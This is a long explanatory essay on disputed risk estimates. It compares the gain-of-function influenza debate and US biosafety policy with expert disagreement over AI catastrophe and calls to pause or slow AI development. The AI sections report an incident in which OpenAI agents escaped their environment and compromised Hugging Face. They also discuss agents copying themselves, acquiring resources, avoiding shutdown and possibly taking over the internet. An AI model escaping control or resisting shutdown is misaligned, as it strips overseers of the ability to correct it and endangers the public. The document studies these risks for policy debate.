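Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had helped found the Cambridge Working Group, and Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security supported the funding pause and offered a sample calculation. US records showed four infections among staff in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. In computer models of outbreaks, one infected worker started a wider epidemic between 5 and 60 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

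They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's population and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected, which gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Records from a government institute's laboratories implied a higher risk, 0.05 to 0.6 percent per full-time worker.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that general accident records did not reflect the precautions in his laboratory. He calculated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how he got from their figure to his.

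| What Fouchier changed | Basis | Times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate in the records | None of the reported infections involved a virus; he counted workers instead of laboratories, and his had ten | 14 |
| Better equipment, training and staff | Assumption | 10 |
| Vaccinated workers | Vaccine about 65 percent effective | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Drugs about 80 percent effective | 5 |
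| Infected workers give off less virus | Assumed effect of the vaccine and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine after an exposure | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Assumption | 2 |
| **All together** | | **About 40 million** |

The first four changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread. Most of the gap comes from the two 100-fold reductions, which together account for a factor of 10,000. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be about once in 3 million years.

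Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed how much vaccines, drugs and quarantine would reduce the risk. Clinical studies suggested that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less contagious, and only if the worker got the drugs quickly and they worked against the altered virus. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure, and in most laboratory infections nobody can identify the cause. In the recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material to other laboratories believing it was harmless, so the precautions in the sending laboratory could not protect people in the receiving ones.

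This objection greatly weakens Fouchier's figure. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Then even a perfect quarantine for the other nine would reduce the chance of spread only tenfold. A worker who doesn't know about the exposure also gets no antiviral drugs, so the two safeguards would tend to fail together, and their combined effect would be closer to a factor of 10 than to 10,000. As in the argument about collider safety reports, most of the risk comes from the small chance that the safeguards fail.

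Lipsitch and Inglesby also called the tenfold reduction for better equipment "arbitrary". They argued that the accident records already reflected the benefits of vaccines and prompt treatment for many of the microbes involved, so Fouchier was counting those benefits twice. Finding no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent, close to the 0.2 percent they had used.

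Their own estimate also had weaknesses, several of which they listed. Laboratories that do these experiments may be safer than the average high-containment laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They took their infection rate from accidents with other kinds of microbe. The records are also too limited to show how often an infection spreads. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) notes that American laboratories reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, none of which passed to anyone else. If each had a 10 percent chance of spreading, there would still be almost a one-in-three chance that none did. None of the 11 involved influenza, so they provide little evidence about how often it would spread.

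In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Klotz (2015) accepts Fouchier's infection rate for one calculation but puts the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at 10 percent. For 30 laboratories working for ten years, and a pandemic that kills 140 million people, the expected loss is 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. If Fouchier's figure for onward spread, about 1 in 100,000, replaces the 10 percent, the expected total is less than half a death.

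Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, complained that Klotz had not justified the 10 percent figure, and said that little more than a handful of laboratories did such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) puts the number at 14 for 2017. Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from stealing a virus. He still saw no valid reason to restrict the research, partly because many of the objections also applied to work on natural viruses.

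### What the official assessment could not measure

Almost any reasonable limit on acceptable risk falls between Fouchier's estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's, so better evidence could have changed the decision. The NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to supply that evidence. The resulting report covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. It cost $1.1 million and ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

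The study's main results on accidents showed how much the risk changed when researchers used altered viruses instead of natural ones (Casagrande, 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). This comparison can show which experiments add the most danger, but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

The NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, say they could not provide it because too much data was missing. They had concluded that human error was the main source of danger. In one scenario, staff were about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. But they found only one source of error rates from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so they borrowed the other rates from industries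 such as aerospace and nuclear power.

The United States had no complete system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently did not know how many high-containment laboratories were operating. Fear of bad publicity also discouraged institutions from sharing what they knew. Ritterson and Casagrande recommended a no-fault reporting system like the one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash, when it emerged that another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier. They thought $5 million a year for biosafety research and accident tracking would make a real difference.

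During the pause, the government's advisers endorsed an accident database, which would have collected the most important missing information. The White House guidance that set the terms for ending the pause did not mention the database, so the pause ended without a plan to collect that information.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* still derives an absolute estimate from Gryphon's assessment, a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind starts a pandemic. That is below what Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply for a dozen or so laboratories and far above what Fouchier's would. The range is plausible, but it depends on the same borrowed error rates, and its upper end is 50 times its lower end.

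### The virologists' case for carrying on

Virologists who opposed the pauses argued that stopping was also risky, because natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century. If researchers know which changes make a bird virus dangerous to people, health officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines early. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, said, "Nature is the ultimate bioterrorist." Fouchier thought the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

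There was some evidence that officials used the results. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after H5N1 samples there showed changes that the ferret experiments had linked to transmission. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those samples were more dangerous than others, so nobody could tell whether the research had improved the decision to send teams. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American in January 2015 that methods of predicting pandemic risk had never identified a strain before it caused a pandemic. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the warning signs that experts looked for.

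Fouchier argued that ferret-adapted viruses would probably spread less well in people, which lowers the risk. But if ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the experiments are also less useful as a warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the example of a method that produces a virus dangerous to humans only a quarter of the time. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, and they still considered that exceptionally high. Health officials who relied on the results would prepare for the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier maintained that ferrets could still reveal the basic biology of airborne spread, as mice do for immunology, as long as researchers checked the results before applying them to people.

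Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought these experiments should be compared with other influenza research that the same money could fund. By that test, the chance of an unexpected discovery doesn't favor the riskier option, because safer research can also lead to surprises. This is a good answer to the claim that all knowledge may prove useful, but it doesn't cover questions that only a dangerous experiment can answer, and Lipsitch accepted that some exist.

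The pauses delayed work. In 2017 Fouchier said he hoped to resubmit proposals that had been approved before the funding stopped in 2014. Nobody seems to have measured how much the delay set back preparedness, though economists made a similar measurement for stem cell research after 2001. The virologists' complaint is most convincing where a pause stops routine work on vaccines or natural outbreaks, and within about a year officials had lifted the 2014 pause for several influenza and MERS studies.

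### How much risk is too much

Better data would have narrowed the range of estimates, but the two sides had never agreed on how much risk they would accept. Klotz thought 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year was clearly too many, since no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that many expected deaths. Fouchier called his own figure negligible and compared it with the danger from nature. The official rules adopted in 2017 required only that the potential benefits justify the potential risks. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the rules did not explicitly require the benefits to exceed the risks. Ritterson and Casagrande found that without absolute numbers, the debate kept returning to what level of risk was acceptable.

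The people who made the estimates also had something at stake. Fouchier disclosed that his research had European and American public funding and that he held a related patent. Lipsitch had campaigned for a halt before he published his figures. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no stake in the outcome. Gryphon came closer to that, but it worked under contract to the NIH, the main funder of the disputed experiments. These interests don't show that anyone's numbers were wrong, but they matter because readers have to trust the person making the estimate when it depends on a guess of 10 or 100.

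Some participants thought the question had never been purely technical. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (2013) treated it as a dispute over values as well as facts. At a 2014 symposium summarized in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the microbiologist David Relman listed the global distribution of risks and benefits, questions of justice, and public trust among the unresolved issues. A pandemic would reach countries that had no say in the research and might be the last to receive a vaccine. Data on laboratory accidents would not answer this objection, which resembles Albert Schweitzer's complaint about nuclear fallout.

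The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to measure. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, notes that it depends on the unpredictable actions of people who want to cause harm. Experts might agree on how often laboratory workers become infected and still disagree about whether to publish a result that will remain available forever.

### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

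The health department adopted a review system in December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19. A department-level panel would examine any proposed research likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen. To pass, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and there had to be no safer, equally effective way to answer the question. Collins did not consider this a significant change. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward", but thought a proper review should reject such experiments altogether.

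The panel reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, allowed only the less dangerous part of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet when researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

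The COVID-19 pandemic turned this specialist argument into a political one. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, China, near an institute that had altered bat coronaviruses with NIH money. There is no definitive evidence that the virus came from either a laboratory or an animal market. The NIH had decided that the 2014 funding pause did not apply to the Wuhan project. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, and Fauci denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review.

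In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, which dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. The policy did not take effect as planned on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing his science office to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federally funded research that might make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said that earlier policies relied too much on researchers to report themselves.

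NIH's *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security* reported a 120-day deadline for a new policy. The policy took more than a year, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, dates its release to July 28, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes further than a pause. It states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance" and prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might fall into that category, a new independent body must review it and determine that it does not. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and such a ban would require new legislation.

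Scientists still have to judge the risk under the new policy. It bans work with a "substantial risk" of making a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven ways, if the work could also have serious consequences for society, but it doesn't put a number on either condition. A wider group of projects needs review if experts expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Lipsitch and Fouchier could therefore classify the same experiment differently. Researchers still make the first assessment of their own proposals, but they now do so under penalty of law, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals they declare safe.

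Critics have again objected that restricting research harms preparedness. One expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) said that biosecurity "demands flexible research, not just rules", and asked what gap another committee would fill. The policy does allow work on essential medical products, and it provides for faster review in a declared emergency or when national security requires it.

The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued their own guidance, which the policy requires by mid-January 2027, and the new review system is running. As in 2012 and 2014, the suspension can end once rules are in place, even if no one has found out how likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic.

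## How far apart AI experts are on the risk

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic range from almost zero to almost certain. AI has never caused one, so they have no past cases to count, whereas influenza researchers could at least argue about accident records.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent. The estimate covers the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A colleague had just resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so he was mainly worried about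 what companies will build next. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 800 million lives.

Some estimates are much higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, and more than 80 percent for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent while their companies continue to build the technology.

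Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, put the risk below 1 percent in 2023. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, which will spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity did. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) favor this view in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and want policymakers to deal with harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

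Many of these figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies within ten years, but other people often give no date, and "doom" can also mean that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. The same person could give 10 percent for extinction and 40 percent for loss of control without contradicting themselves.

### What surveys and forecasting panels found

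Surveys avoid some of this confusion by asking everyone the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

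| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Panelists disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 70 percent. Panelists disagreed about what would happen next, because some expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happened.

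Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked a different question and got a very different impression. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6 percent, with 4,260 usable responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Another 4 percent mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each more common, at about 9 to 11 percent. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

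These answers show what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for probabilities, because they think such questions treat researchers as able to predict the future and hide their uncertainty. Their data are from 2024, although they published them in 2026.

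A 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others ran for AI Impacts has been criticized and is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still the usual source for claims about what AI researchers believe. It had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15 percent according to AI Impacts. In one version of the question, the organizers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

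AI Impacts defends the result in its *FAQ* by pointing out that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5 percent and one of 10 percent. That is a fair answer to complaints about the exact wording, but not to objections to the whole approach. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined to take part because of how the questions framed AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

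*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of the first number people see). Selection can make a large difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, ten times the researchers' figure. The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey of the public, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

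Few surveys measure how much risk respondents would accept. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. According to the think tank's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. But most respondents were not AI researchers, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, supported the project.

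### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

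Participants first rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The table shows the average first ratings for five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
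|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

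The first three beliefs tended to go together, and Field calls this cluster the "controllable tool" view of AI. People who held it usually wanted more capable AI sooner. The last two formed another cluster, the "uncontrollable agent" view, which was more common among safety researchers. But the clusters overlap. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 percent thought the danger was overstated, at least a fifth of participants must have believed both.

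Participants who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Scalable oversight, for example, means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among participants who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Another safety concept, instrumental convergence, is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21 percent of participants knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

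Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the study. The worried participants also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could equally say that they worry because they don't understand how real systems work.

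The passages were the best test of Field's explanation because readers were randomly assigned to them. They barely changed anyone's mind. Less than five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject, but the result suggests that the two groups don't disagree because of a few missing facts.

### When skeptics and worried forecasters worked together

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

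The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study.

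The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Such harm included large falls in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come, and whether people would have time to prevent it.

A gap this wide can change a decision. Suppose advanced AI would save 100 million lives this century and an existential catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The break-even risk would be 1.25 percent, which lies between the two groups' estimates, so the decision would depend on which group was right. But as in the funder example, a pause to gather evidence is worth little if the evidence is unlikely to settle the question. Even 0.12 percent is 400 times the risk that Arthur Compton reportedly would have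 accepted for the first atomic test, although the experiment with percentages and odds suggests that such small estimates are unreliable.

### Why new evidence leaves the gap open

Skeptics and worried experts can both respond sensibly to the same event and end up further apart. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control, and that this is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, an expert who had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent should raise it to 0.24 percent, and one who had put it at 20 percent should raise it to 33 percent. To bring the skeptic up to 20 percent, the event would have to be about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world, and few events short of a disaster could be such strong evidence.

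The two sides also disagree about how much an event reveals about the risk. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may see an escape as an ordinary security failure that engineers can fix, while someone who thinks of it as an agent may see an early sign of a drive for control. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. After reading one of the passages in Field's study, a participant complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A lack of evidence from current systems does little to reassure people who expect the danger to appear only in later ones.

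Forecasters' track records have not settled the matter either. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity, and 38 of their shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance to the score AI reached on a test of difficult mathematics problems, while specialists had given it 21.4 percent.

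This counts somewhat against forecasters who were skeptical because they expected slow progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines another group, three-quarters of whom put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction above 10 percent. Their median predictions of 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether more capable systems will kill people.

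AI systems also change between measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some abilities appear suddenly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are, so a safety test of one model is uncertain evidence about its successor. The K12 bacterium that biologists tested in the 1970s, by contrast, stayed much the same from one experiment to the next.

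### Faster progress and an escape in 2026

Evidence from 2026 weakened the skeptical argument that advanced AI is too far away to worry about. In Field's survey, 42 percent had agreed with that argument. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person.

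In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published that November, found that time horizons at a 50 percent success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

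These are mostly software tasks, so they measure ability rather than danger. They matter to the risk mainly because they make rapid progress seem more likely. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's medians for 2100 (2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress) and considers only those two scenarios. If the expert raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent, the overall risk rises from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. This increase is substantial but much smaller than the gap between the skeptics and the worried group.

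The other new evidence was about control of AI systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its development of advanced models.

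The incident makes it harder to believe that developers can always contain a badly behaved system. It only partly answers the question in the 2024 study, which also covered whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described this further step in an essay on agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. He thought a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

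Some experts became more worried. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, had earlier put the risk of a catastrophe at 46 percent. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He seems to expect the danger sooner, though his overall figure may not have changed. Many respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had also revised their predictions in recent months, according to its lead author, who expected that the loss-of-control incidents would have influenced the results if they had happened before the survey closed.

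Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed their forecasts little between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about three-quarters stayed within a point of their first forecast, 15 percent raised it by more, and 11 percent lowered it by more. The scale measures the importance of the impact, whether good or bad. The panel answered before the escape. O’Donovan and colleagues had not changed their position by March either, and presented their 3 percent figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term risks.

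*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could give that answer without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, because a researcher who puts it at 2 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent may both think it is too high.

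## Calls to pause or slow AI, and the replies

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have asked developers to stop or slow work on the most capable AI systems. The first calls were for a pause. In 2026, company leaders began asking for a slowdown, which they call "pacing the frontier" (the most advanced models are usually called "frontier" models). No government has imposed a pause or a slowdown, though two companies have briefly held back some of their own work.

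In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. No company stopped. In April Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the pause might have had little effect on the leading company. In July Musk announced his own AI company.

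The institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it. Such a prohibition would be much harder to end than one with a fixed end date, because scientists would first have to come close to agreeing on the size of the risk.

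The calls of 2026 came mostly from inside the industry. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down. The 1,386 signers included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei set out a plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). About 400 researchers then asked for an international regulator, before Amodei added numbers to his plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

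| Call | What would stop | How long, or until when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No company stopped |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | No government adopted it |
| Company employees, July 2026 | Nothing yet; they asked for tools to slow AI | No date | Company heads published plans of their own |
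| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; companies would advance more slowly | Perhaps "an extra year or two" | Anthropic let in outside evaluators |
| About 400 researchers, October 2026 | Nothing; a new body would enforce safety standards | No end date | President Trump had already rejected international governance of AI |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days by law | No law yet; Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait |
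| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress beyond each agreed limit on capability | Until safeguards are adequate | No first limit set |

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

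He still rejects a pause. In his second essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed they could. He also objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, since it depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems.

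Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the weak point in Amodei's argument is the claim that careful work can make the risk very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

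People who agree about the danger of today's methods can therefore disagree about whether a slowdown is enough. If steady engineering gradually makes AI safer, every extra month helps, and a slowdown brings many of the benefits of a pause with fewer drawbacks. But if nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people, delaying such a system by six months helps only if somebody learns how in that time.

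The disagreement sharpened when the second essay gave specific numbers. Amodei wants a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which he called a "first small step". It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

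Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replied that 85 kilometers an hour would have been a fairer comparison. He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of models before it lost the ability to stop them. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and he suspected that the real number of generations would be lower.

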